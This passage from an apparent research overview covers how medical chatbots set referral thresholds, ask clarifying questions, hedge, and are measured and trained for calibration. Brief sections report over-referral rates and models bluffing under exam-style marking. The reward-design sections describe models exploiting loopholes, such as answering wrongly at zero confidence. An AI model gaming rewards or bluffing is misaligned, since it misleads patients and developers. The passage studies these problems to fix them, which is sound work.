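| How much worse a missed emergency is | Refer when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 5 times | 17% |
| 10 times | 9% |
| 50 times | 2% |
| 100 times | 1% |

If a missed emergency is 50 times worse than a needless visit, the model should send someone to hospital once their chance of needing it reaches about 2%. Up to 98% of the people just above that threshold will turn out not to have needed to go, even if the model is good at medicine.

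The rule also shows when the model should ask a question first. Suppose 2,000 people ask about blood in their phlegm, and 20 of them have an emergency. Of the 2,000, 100 have trouble breathing, including 15 of the 20 with an emergency. The table treats each missed emergency as being as bad as 50 needless visits.

| What the model does | Needless visits | Missed emergencies | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
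| Sends everyone to hospital | 1,980 | 0 | 1,980 |
| Sends no one | 0 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Asks about breathing and sends those who have trouble | 85 | 5 | 335 |

Asking about trouble breathing is useful because the answer puts people above or below the 2% threshold. Of those with trouble breathing, 15% have an emergency, compared with about 0.3% of the rest. A question that couldn't change the advice in this way only takes up time. Some people will never reply, so it is safer to put the warning about breathing in the same message as the question.

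Pauker and Kassirer introduced the rule to medicine in 1975 to decide when a doctor should treat a disease without being certain of the diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* sets out their version, which compares the outcomes with and without treatment for people who have the disease and for people who don't. In those terms, C_miss is the harm that treatment would have prevented. If a hospital can do nothing for a condition, failing to send the person there does little harm, however serious the condition is.

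### Who sets the costs

Language models already behave as if they had a cost ratio, even if nobody chose it. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) measured these ratios using 1,248 variants of written cases from an earlier test of ChatGPT Health. They asked a model for the probability that each patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for its recommendation. They then calculated which probability threshold best explained the recommendations. The ratios varied widely between models, and between reasoning settings of the same model.

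The models were good at ranking cases by risk. For a randomly chosen emergency and non-emergency, the four models the paper highlights would give the emergency the higher probability 88% to 94% of the time. When GPT-5-mini was told that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as a needless visit, the share of clear emergencies it referred rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in needless referrals. Lowering the threshold for referral would normally add some needless referrals, so the instruction may also have made the model apply its own estimates more consistently.

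A developer can't assume that such instructions will work. GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratios closely, Claude models moved in the right direction but not far enough, and GPT-5-mini barely responded at its minimum reasoning setting. Most of the models' stated probabilities were also inaccurate. Yamin and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold from a sample of cases that local clinicians have reviewed, which works as long as the model still ranks the cases in the right order.

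The right ratio differs between places. A needless visit takes an evening for someone who lives ten minutes from a free hospital, but could mean losing a week's wages for someone a day's journey from a hospital that charges. If the visit is five times as bad for the second person and nothing else changes, the threshold rises from 2% to 9%. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a study of rural Burkina Faso, applies threshold analysis where diagnostic facilities are scarce, and extends it from treatment to decisions about referring patients to a higher level of care.

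Physicians can estimate the medical harm of each choice, but they have no special authority to say how much a week's lost wages should count. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* counts monetary costs and psychosocial harm as well as medical harm. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports that treatment thresholds depend on how ill the patient is and on how heavily individual clinicians and patients weigh each risk. It also reports that experts haven't agreed on the best way to set these thresholds.

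One practical method is to ask panel members how many needless visits they would accept to catch one more emergency. An answer of 50 gives the 2% threshold. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes a similar approach, in which clinicians weigh the harms of the two errors intuitively. A developer could put the same question to patients and emergency departments, since needless visits burden them. The developer shouldn't set the threshold alone, because a missed emergency can damage its reputation while a thousand needless visits have almost no effect on it.

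### How HealthBench marks uncertainty

HealthBench covers these decisions mainly through two of its themes, context-seeking and responding under uncertainty. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, describes these themes as dealing with missing information and unsettled medical knowledge. That description doesn't include gaps in the model's own knowledge. A rubric is used to grade only the answer, so a lucky guess scores as well as real knowledge.

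*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) includes an uncertainty case in which the user demands the cause of a headache and refuses to give any more information. A model earns 5 points for hedging or answering conditionally, and 5 for answering the question and recommending professional advice. Neither criterion requires the model to mention the warning signs that make a headache an emergency, so a vague answer that automatically recommends seeing a professional could earn all 10 points.

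Other criteria discourage unnecessary questions. When a clinician reports that a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis is rapidly getting worse, the model earns points for not asking for context it doesn't need. In another case, a patient with haemophilia is bleeding into a joint and losing blood pressure. The model earns 10 points if it tells the user within the first sentence or two to call for help, and loses 10 if it doesn't direct the user to emergency help.

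HealthBench's physicians also sorted its emergency conversations by urgency. You, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage*, found 453 with a single majority verdict, of which 139 were emergencies, 134 were not, and 180 depended on facts the user hadn't given. For those 180, HealthBench accepts either a question about the missing facts or an explanation of which circumstances would call for emergency care. Hua and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which the model should ask before it recommends a level of care. A model trained on one standard and tested on the other may be marked down for behaviour that the first standard accepts.

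Points on a rubric also imply a referral threshold. Suppose a panel gives 10 points for sending a real emergency to hospital and deducts 5 for sending a harmless case, and the rubrics for the two cases have the same total. A model that can't tell the cases apart scores higher by referring only when the probability of an emergency, p, exceeds 33%, because that is when 10 × p is greater than 5 × (1 − p). Few of the physicians who wrote those points would choose that threshold if asked directly. To train a model towards a 2% threshold, the deduction would have to be about a fiftieth of the reward, or 0.2 points.

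Few developers publish scores by theme. The figures below come from *MedPsy* (2026), which introduces two small medical models and compares them with other open models.

| Model | All themes | Context-seeking | Responding under uncertainty | Emergency referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 63.0 | 57.7 | 64.3 | 74.0 |
| MedGemma 27B | 65.0 | 58.7 | 66.3 | 73.0 |
| MedPsy-4B | 74.0 | 71.7 | 76.3 | 81.7 |

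These scores come from a lenient grader. With a stricter one, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's overall score fell from 63.0 to 36.7, so it is better to compare the columns with each other than to compare the scores with OpenAI's. All three models did worse at asking for context than at handling uncertainty. The context-seeking rubrics may be harder, but *LiveMedBench* (2026), which scores models on similar themes, found the same order. Most models responded well under uncertainty, but even the best often failed to gather missing information before giving advice.

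Training can improve a model's context awareness. MedPsy-4B started from Qwen3-4B-Thinking and was trained to imitate answers from Baichuan's much larger M3 model, then trained with reinforcement learning. On HealthBench Hard, its context-awareness score rose from 25.4 to 50.7, while its accuracy score rose much less, from 54.8 to 63.5. In OpenAI's June 2026 comparison, physicians found that GPT-5.5 Instant failed to seek needed context less often than older models or physicians did, but OpenAI's post gives no scores by theme.

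### Whether models ask before advising

In CARE-Bench, Hua and colleagues rebuilt 500 cases from medical conversations and revealed each patient's information in up to three stages. At each stage, a model wrote a reply, and GPT-5.5 classified it as asking for information, recommending self-care, recommending a routine appointment or recommending urgent care. When the right action was to ask, the eleven models did so only 19.0% of the time. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%. When the models failed to ask, they most often recommended a routine appointment.

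These figures may understate how often models ask questions. Each reply gets one label, so a reply that gives advice and ends with questions can count as advice. The test also cut replies off at 300 tokens, which could remove questions because models often put them last. This may have affected 14.3% of the replies written without the instruction. But users may never reach questions at the end of a reply, so the low rates still point to a real problem.

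The models also differed in which mistakes they made. With the short instruction, GPT-5.5 missed 5.5% of cases that needed professional care, but recommended such care in 56.9% of cases where the right action was self-care or asking a question. Gemini Pro missed 63.7% of the cases that needed professional care and over-referred in 14.6% of the others. A developer could make either model look safe by reporting only one of these rates.

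It helps to ask the model separately whether it has enough information. You et al. tested five models on 135 stages from CARE-Bench, 37 of which called for more information. When the models had to choose between asking for more information and three levels of care, the best model identified 10 of the 37, and a decision model named Jev identified 3. When Jev was asked only whether the information was sufficient, it identified 36, but it also wrongly classed 54 of the other 98 stages as needing more. A stricter threshold, chosen on other cases, gave a better balance, with 26 identified and 15 false alarms. The researchers turned the models' reasoning off or kept it to a minimum, so models allowed to reason more might do better.

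In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues at Google (2025) tested whether people want a chatbot to ask them questions. They first interviewed ten people who used chatbots for their own symptoms, and eight preferred one that asked questions for several turns before answering. In the next study, a chatbot scattered questions through its long answers, and only one of ten people directly answered any. One participant thought the questions were rhetorical.

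The team then compared the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash with a version trained to ask questions, in a study of 130 people. The ordinary model asked a clarifying question in 8.0% of its first replies and the new version in 87.7%. People rated the new version as more helpful and better suited to their situation, but showed no clear preference for using it in future. The new version also displayed answers and questions in separate columns, so the layout may explain part of the difference in ratings. The study measured people's opinions and did not test whether they got better advice.

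*MedRoundsQA* (2026), which tests models on simulated consultations, found that asking more questions barely improved accuracy beyond a short interview, because the extra questions mostly revealed little. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), a study of fifteen people, one participant invited the chatbot to ask everything it needed, but users who were overwhelmed by a list of questions asked for one at a time. Seven participants couldn't clearly recall details such as when their symptoms began, and four worried that answering "maybe" would make them seem less credible. The model should therefore make clear that a rough answer is fine.

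Even recent models may stop asking questions too soon if the user wants a quick answer. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), which uses simulated users, describes a case in which GPT-6 Sol stayed focused, as the patient had asked, but never obtained some of the missing history. The paper suggests briefly explaining why a question matters and then asking only a few questions.

### How people read hedged answers

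Small changes in wording have large effects on whether people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured this with non-medical questions.

| How the answer begins | People who relied on it (%) |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4 |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52 |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68 |
| "I am certain it's" | 96 |

If people react to medical answers in the same way, a careless hedge could make them ignore good advice. When a model is unsure of the cause but confident about the action, it should say so: "I can't tell what is causing this, but you need to see someone today." Writing "I'm not sure, maybe go to hospital" casts doubt on the action too.

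The way an interface displays uncertainty also affects how people use a model's answers. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight hard medical questions with help from a model that was wrong on half of them. Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the model more. Showing an uncertainty score for the whole answer, or for each step in the reasoning, made people less confident in their own answers without increasing agreement. The step-by-step scores also led people to check fewer outside sources. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, though the difficulty of the questions may have left little room for improvement.

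The same paper cites an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than the impersonal "there is uncertainty, but...". Panels could test phrasings like these on users before writing one into a criterion.

Models may also be less likely to express uncertainty when it matters most. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious. A rubric can counter this by covering questions from frightened users and requiring answers that are still honest about the risk.

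### Hedging, blame and disclaimers

One objection to hedging is that it moves work from the company to the user. Some people turn to a chatbot because they can't afford a doctor, so telling them to "consult a professional" doesn't help them. The company, meanwhile, can point to that advice if the answer turns out to be wrong. On this view, a developer should improve the model's answers and let it state them without hedging.

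The usual reply is that a mistake without a warning does more harm, because the reader has no reason to check it. This is persuasive for drug doses and possible emergencies, where one error can outweigh many hours of unnecessary checking, but less so for a question about dry skin. As with referrals, a warning is worth the reader's time if the chance of an error, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds the burden of checking.

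Both sides have a point, and a hedge can satisfy both only if it is selective. Suppose 10 of 100 answers contain a serious error. If the model flags 20 answers, including 8 of the wrong ones, a reader who checks those 20 will catch most of the errors. Putting the same warning on all 100 wouldn't help the reader decide which to check. A blanket disclaimer therefore protects the company without making users much safer, and it burdens those who got a correct answer.

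Replacing the standard disclaimer with more detailed general warnings may not be enough. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, showed some of their 500 participants the standard disclaimer and others a set of cards describing specific risks, with examples. Average trust in AI for health information was 3.13 out of 5 with the disclaimer and 2.73 with the cards. But the cards didn't make people more confident about when to rely on AI. Average confidence was 3.97 with the disclaimer and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that could be due to chance. People who knew more about AI gained confidence from the cards, while those who dislike analytical thinking lost some. Every group saw a warning, so the experiment can't show whether the standard disclaimer is better than none.

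The cards described what AI gets wrong in general, but a user deciding whether to skip tonight's blood thinner needs to know which part of the answer they got is doubtful and who can resolve the doubt. A panel can write a rubric that gives points for naming the doubtful part and the person to ask, and no points for a caution that could accompany any answer.

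## Measuring and training a model's confidence

Hedging helps readers only if the model hedges more on wrong answers. To check this, a developer needs the model's confidence score for each answer and a record of which answers were right.

### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right. Suppose a model answers ten medical questions at 90% confidence and ten at 60%, and gets six right in each group. Its confidence matches its accuracy in the 60% group but is too high in the 90% group.

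Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − accuracy|

The gap is 30 points in the 90% group and zero in the 60% group, so the ECE is 15 points. Real models state many different percentages, so researchers usually sort the answers into ten bands of confidence. Some developers instead report the root-mean-square (RMS) error. They square the gaps, average them and take the square root. In the two-group example, the RMS error would be 21 points, because squaring gives large gaps more weight. One developer's RMS error therefore isn't directly comparable with another's ECE.

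The Brier score is calculated without grouping answers. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer gives a squared difference of 0.01 and a wrong one gives 0.81. Lower scores are better, and the model in the example scores 0.285.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means separation no better than chance. The example scores 0.5 because the model was right as often at 60% confidence as at 90%.

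The table compares this model with two others that also get 12 of the 20 questions right.

| Stated confidence | ECE (points) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on ten answers, 60% on ten, six right in each | 15 | 0.285 | 0.50 |
| 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 95% on the 12 right answers, 85% on the 8 wrong ones | 37 | 0.291 | 1.00 |

The second model is perfectly calibrated, but a reader can't use its confidence to decide which answers to check. The third is very badly calibrated, yet a developer could make it very useful by treating any confidence below 90% as a warning. Developers should therefore report AUROC alongside ECE.

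Small tests give unreliable figures. Even if a model's stated confidence of 60% were exactly right, its accuracy on ten answers given with that confidence would differ from 60% by about 12 points on average, through chance alone. A developer needs hundreds of answers, and more if it wants separate figures for heart disease and childhood fevers.

### Where the number comes from

The measure of confidence that takes the least computation is the probability the model gives each token as it writes, since it requires no extra text. But this probability depends on wording as well as facts. A model that is certain about an infection may look unsure because it divides its probability between "bronchitis" and "a chest infection". Outsiders also can't always get these probabilities. OpenAI's interface didn't supply them for GPT-5 when Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues tested it for *When Confidence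 Fails* (2026).

A developer can also prompt the model for its confidence as a percentage, which takes one short extra reply. But many models give a figure close to 90% whatever the question, and the stated figure can differ widely from the confidence implied by the model's token probabilities. In one of Tahermazandarani and colleagues' tests, Llama 3's stated confidence averaged 97%, while its token probabilities implied 28%.

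Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. Semantic entropy does this by grouping answers that mean the same thing and measuring how widely they spread across the groups:

entropy = −(sum over groups of share × ln(share))

If all ten answers to a question name an infection, the entropy is zero. If eight name an infection and two name a clot in the lung, it is 0.50, and an even split gives 0.69. The method requires ten answers instead of one, and when the answers are free text, another model has to decide which ones mean the same thing. It also misses consistent mistakes, because a model that has learned the wrong dose of a drug may give that dose in all ten answers.

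Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers instead of a percentage. The developer samples the model's replies to questions with known answers and chooses how often an answer must appear to be included, so that the set contains the right answer for, say, 90% of the questions. The developer then applies this cut-off to new questions. A set containing only "infection" indicates confidence, and one containing "infection" and "clot" indicates doubt. The 90% holds only if the new questions resemble the old ones, and because it is an average, the sets can omit the right answer more often in a particular specialty.

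In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) compared these methods on 1,810 clinical questions from eleven specialties. They tested ten open models, which wrote out their reasoning before choosing one of four options. Semantic entropy worked best overall. They also tried a method that needs less computation, for models that reason at length. It counts the tokens, self-directed questions and uses of "Wait" in the reasoning. A simple formula, fitted on 40% of the questions, turns these counts into a confidence score. The table gives the results for two reasoning models.

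| Method | Answers needed | AUROC, DeepSeek-R1-70B | AUROC, s1.1-32B | ECE (points), DeepSeek-R1-70B | ECE (points), s1.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 1 | 0.661 | 0.735 | 16.8 | 15.9 |
| Counts from the reasoning | 1 | 0.793 | 0.769 | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.837 | 0.861 | 5.1 | 6.5 |

The counts have the lowest ECE partly because the researchers fitted that formula to known right and wrong answers, which they didn't do for the other methods. AUROC is the fairer comparison, and semantic entropy scores highest on it.

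More accurate models didn't always have better confidence scores. In obstetrics and gynaecology, a small Llama model with 3 billion weights got only about 51% of questions right, but its semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers better than any other model's. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B was more accurate than Llama-3.1-70B (about 89% compared with 85%) but had worse calibration. On questions about procedures, OpenBioLLM-70B, a model with extra biomedical training, was the most accurate but had the worst calibration and was the worst at separating right from wrong answers.

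Conformal prediction sets also varied in how often they contained the right answer. With a target of 90%, they did so 93.8% of the time for DeepSeek-R1-70B and 85.5% for Llama-3.1-70B. OpenBioLLM-70B reached 90.1% overall but only 86.2% on infectious diseases, so a developer who tests confidence in one specialty can't assume the result holds for another.

### Confidence in a long answer

All these methods work best when an answer is a single fact, but replies to patients rarely contain just one. If a reply about bloody phlegm comes with a confidence of 85%, that could be the chance that the cause is right, that the advice is right or that every sentence is true. These chances can be very different. For example, if a reply makes 20 independent statements and each is 98% likely to be right, there is only a 67% chance that all of them are.

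Semantic entropy has a related problem, because two long replies almost never mean exactly the same thing. Ten replies might agree that the person should see a doctor today but disagree about the likely cause. A developer could compare only the advice, or break each reply into statements and check how many of the other replies support each one. The second option is more informative, but it takes hundreds of checks for one question.

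Having the model state its confidence in each sentence may be more practical. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes earlier work that did this and based the reward on whether each sentence was true. But sentence-level scores, like fact-checks, can't detect an omission, such as a failure to mention blood thinners, because they cover only what the reply says.

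### What medical tests of confidence have found

Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, used the MetaMedQA test to study whether models can recognise the limits of their knowledge. Some of its questions have no right answer among the options, and others can't be answered at all. The team found that models had difficulty adjusting their confidence and identifying questions that lacked the information needed to answer them.

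These may be separate skills, as *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) argues in a reanalysis of MetaMedQA that includes GPT-5.5. Tahermazandarani and colleagues' results support this. They gave five models 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams and asked for an answer and a confidence percentage for each. They then replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and asked again. The last two columns below come from this second round.

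| Model | Accuracy (%) | Average confidence (%) | ECE (points) | Abstained, right option removed (%) | Wrong at over 80% confidence, right option removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8 | 80.9 | 4.0 | 19.2 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 90.9 | 11.9 | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.6 | 90.1 | 19.3 | 36.8 | 42.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8 | 98.7 | 48.9 | 23.8 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 had by far the best calibration on the ordinary questions, but abstained only half as often as GPT-4o when the correct option was removed. A developer that published only the ECE would therefore make the model look better than it is. However, the test may exaggerate the failure. The question still contained all the clinical facts and only the options had changed, so "insufficient information" wasn't quite true. GPT-5's average confidence also fell to 69.1% in the second round, which suggests that it partly detected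 the problem.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues also added warnings to the original questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. Confidence hardly changed, which they treat as another failure. But the questions still contained all their details, so ignoring a false warning was arguably right.

Script concordance testing assesses how people revise their judgments. The test-taker reads a case and a possible diagnosis, then learns a new fact and judges how it changes the diagnosis's likelihood. If a doctor suspects a clot in the lung, a recent long flight makes it more likely, while a childhood allergy to cats should change nothing. A panel of experts answers the same questions, and the score depends on how well an answer matches theirs, which allows for cases where good doctors disagree.

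PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises a study of this kind that McCoy and colleagues published in NEJM AI in 2025. They gave 750 questions to ten models and compared the results with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 senior physicians. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o with 63.9%. Models matched or beat students on several exams but didn't match senior residents or senior physicians. The models chose extreme answers too often and, according to the student newspaper The Gateway, treated irrelevant details as important about 90% of the time.

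McCoy's university reported that some recent improvements in AI reasoning had made this overconfidence worse, according to Education News Canada (2025). The scores are mixed. DeepSeek R1 and o1-preview, which reason at length, did worse than GPT-4o, which doesn't, but o3 also reasons at length and came first. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may do better. Weighing new facts still matters for chatbots, because users often add them one message at a time. A model that is well calibrated on fixed questions could still overreact when someone with bloody phlegm mentions the cat allergy.

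### Making a wrong answer cost more than "I don't know"

Training causes part of the problem. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) note that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. They attribute much of models' bluffing to how tests are marked. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, which is more than a model gets for admitting it doesn't know. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined use this kind of marking.

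They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold, t, and marking it accordingly. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so the model does best by answering above the threshold and abstaining below it. The table shows the results for a model that is 60% sure.

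| Threshold (t) | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | Answer |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.20 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | Abstain |
| 0.90 | 9 | −3.00 | Abstain |

(The paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.) The reasoning is the same as for the referral threshold, where how sure the model must be depends on how serious each mistake is.

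A developer can use these scores in a test or as a reward in training. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) used them to test finished products that look up documents before answering, with a penalty of 4, which sets the threshold at 80%. It didn't tell the products about the penalty because it aimed to measure how they behave for ordinary customers.

Threshold scoring needs some changes for medicine. It doesn't penalise abstention, but a person who asks about bloody phlegm and is told "I don't know" may do nothing. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and an unhelpful abstention loses 0.5, the model should answer whenever it is more than 62.5% sure, instead of 75%. Threshold scoring also penalises all mistakes equally, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A developer could set a high threshold for drug doses and a low one for the likely cause of a mild rash, and have physicians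 decide which questions belong in each group.

Long answers are harder to score. Kalai and colleagues suggest counting an open-ended answer as wrong if it contains any false statement, but then an answer with one trivial slip loses as many points as one that is wrong throughout. Penalising each false statement separately would be fairer, though, as with Baichuan's fact-checking penalty, the developer would have to stop the model from avoiding penalties by saying little.

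### Rewarding an accurate percentage

Threshold scoring teaches a model when to answer but doesn't produce a percentage. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a method that does, called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence, q, and receives:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the second term is the Brier score for that answer. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time on a certain kind of question. If it reports 100% confidence, its reward is 1 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. If it reports 60%, its reward is 0.84 when it is right and −0.36 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.36, the highest possible. If the model's chance of being right is p and it reports p, its average reward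 is p². This rises with p, so the model also gets a higher average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Both terms are necessary. With the Brier term alone, an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, given with 60% confidence, would score −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would score 0, the maximum. Adding the reward for correctness removes this incentive to answer wrongly, because the wrong answer still scores 0 and the honest one now averages 0.36.

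The logarithmic score, a common alternative penalty, can grow without limit when a confident answer is wrong. Combined with the same reward for correctness, it would give the honest answer at 60% confidence an average of −0.07, so the deliberately wrong answer would again score higher. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* reports that models exploit such loopholes when trained on practical datasets.

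The RLCR reward equals twice the average threshold score over all thresholds t from 0 to 1, after each score is multiplied by 1 − t. This scaling means that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. A model with confidence q answers at every threshold below q, so the doubled average is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. RLCR therefore trains the model for every threshold, and a developer can choose one after training.

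Damani and colleagues used RLCR to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a general-knowledge test that supplies paragraphs to read. They removed some of the paragraphs needed for the answers. They then tested the trained models on six other sets of questions.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | HotpotQA ECE (points) | Other tests, accuracy (%) | Other tests, ECE (points) |
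|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 53 | 53.3 | 40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0 | 37 | 53.9 | 46 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 3 | 56.2 | 21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on questions like those used in training, with almost no loss of accuracy. On other kinds of questions, the error was still 21 points, and the model sometimes assigned high confidence to contradictory answers. A developer that used RLCR on exam questions would therefore have to test the model again on patients' questions.

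The reward lowered the ECE more than instructions did. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a percentage lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 37 points to 34. RLCR's answers, including this analysis, were nearly three times as long as the ordinary model's. Without the analysis, they were only slightly longer, and the ECE was 9 points. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence the model expresses in its reasoning.

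Studies that test these rewards on medical questions are few and narrow. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train models to state their confidence accurately, and its datasets include the MedQA exam questions. *CARE* (2026) trains a model to answer questions about medical images and ties the reward to the probability the model gives its answer, so a more confident answer earns a larger reward if it is right and a larger penalty if it is wrong.

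That principle doesn't guarantee calibration. Suppose a right answer scored plus q and a wrong one minus q, where q is the model's stated confidence. A model that was 60% sure would then score 0.12 on average by stating 60% and 0.20 by stating 100%. A developer building such a reward should check by calculation that stating an accurate percentage gives the highest average score.

Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis trained three clinical models to predict patients' risks from hospital notes and to express more uncertainty when a prediction was likely to be wrong. Miller reports in *Clinical AI that is more honest about what it doesn’t know* that calibration improved on all five prediction tasks without reducing the models' ability to tell high-risk from low-risk cases. Hospital records eventually show whether such predictions were right, but nobody records the outcome for most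 patients' questions to a chatbot, so physicians would have to judge whether the answers were right.

### Muse Spark's results on general tests

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026, gives unusually detailed confidence results for a large commercial model. Meta compared Muse Spark with three rivals on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, asking each model for an answer and a percentage for its confidence. It also used AbstentionBench, which contains unanswerable, ambiguous and badly posed questions. AUROC is on a scale of 0 to 100 here, and 50 is no better than chance.

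| Model | RMS calibration error | AUROC | Correct abstention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 50.3 | 58.7 | 59.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.6 | 64.9 | 64.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.6 | 61.2 | 64.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0 | 64.2 | 65.0 |

Muse Spark had the lowest AUROC and the lowest rate of correct abstention, although it had led GPT-5.4 on HealthBench Hard in Meta's own comparison. The AUROC gap between Muse Spark and Claude is within the margin of error, but the gaps with GPT-5.4 and Gemini are probably real. Muse Spark's calibration error was slightly lower than Gemini's. None of the models did well. They gave most answers with 80% to 100% confidence, and even GPT-5.4's answers with about 99% confidence were right only about 47% of the time.

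Muse Spark's calibration error of 50.3 is an RMS figure from questions chosen for their difficulty, so it doesn't show that the model's confidence in health answers is off by 50 points. A model that always says 90% will be off by 45 points on questions it gets right 45% of the time, but only by 5 points on questions it gets right 85% of the time. Everyday health questions may be closer to the easier set. The low AUROC is harder to attribute to difficult questions, because it means the model's confidence gave little indication of which answers to trust. The AUROC could also be better on health questions, but Meta would have to test that directly.

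AbstentionBench is more relevant because health questions are often ambiguous or lack important facts. But its abstention rate counts only the questions a model should decline, so a model that declined everything would score 100%. Declining is also often the wrong response in medicine, because the model should instead ask for the missing fact or give safety advice.

Another of Meta's tests, SimpleQA Verified, shows both sides of the trade-off. It consists of short factual questions, with each answer recorded as right, wrong or missing. The last two columns below apply threshold scoring to Meta's percentages, though the models weren't told about any penalty.

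| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | No answer (%) | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 67.6 | 23.4 | 9.0 | 44.2 | −2.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.8 | 46.0 | 8.2 | −0.2 | −92.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.6 | 36.0 | 17.4 | 10.6 | −61.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2 | 19.2 | 4.6 | 57.0 | 18.7 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered about the same share of questions correctly, but Claude abstained twice as often and so made far fewer mistakes. Ordinary accuracy doesn't show this difference. Muse Spark does well here mainly because it answers more questions correctly.

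It also did best when Meta removed the images from questions about charts, giving an invented answer 35.0% of the time, compared with 48.8% to 86.8% for the other models. The same problem could arise when a user asks about a rash but forgets to attach the photo. The mixed results suggest that whether a model abstains depends heavily on what kind of information is missing.

### Writing criteria that don't reward bluffing

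Rubrics can encourage overconfidence in the same way as ordinary exam marking. If a criterion gives 5 points for naming a drug's correct maximum dose and the rubric has no penalty for a wrong one, a confident guess can only raise the score.

As with referrals, the points imply a threshold:

threshold = penalty / (penalty + reward)

With a penalty of 8 for a wrong dose, a dose would be worth stating only if the model were more than 62% confident in it. A penalty of 15 would raise this threshold to 75%. Zhu and colleagues' scheme, which gives +1 for a correct statement and −1 for a wrong one, implies a threshold of 50%. That may be adequate for a list of possible causes but seems low for a dose.

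Physicians' rankings, like a badly written rubric, can reward a model for sounding confident. People who compare answers often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, and reward models learn this preference, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). A developer could reduce the problem by telling physicians which statements are false before they rank the answers.

A panel can also reward the right amount of hedging without asking for a percentage. The points below are for a question about a drug's maximum dose.

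| What the answer does | Points if the dose is right | Points if the dose is wrong |
|---|---|---|
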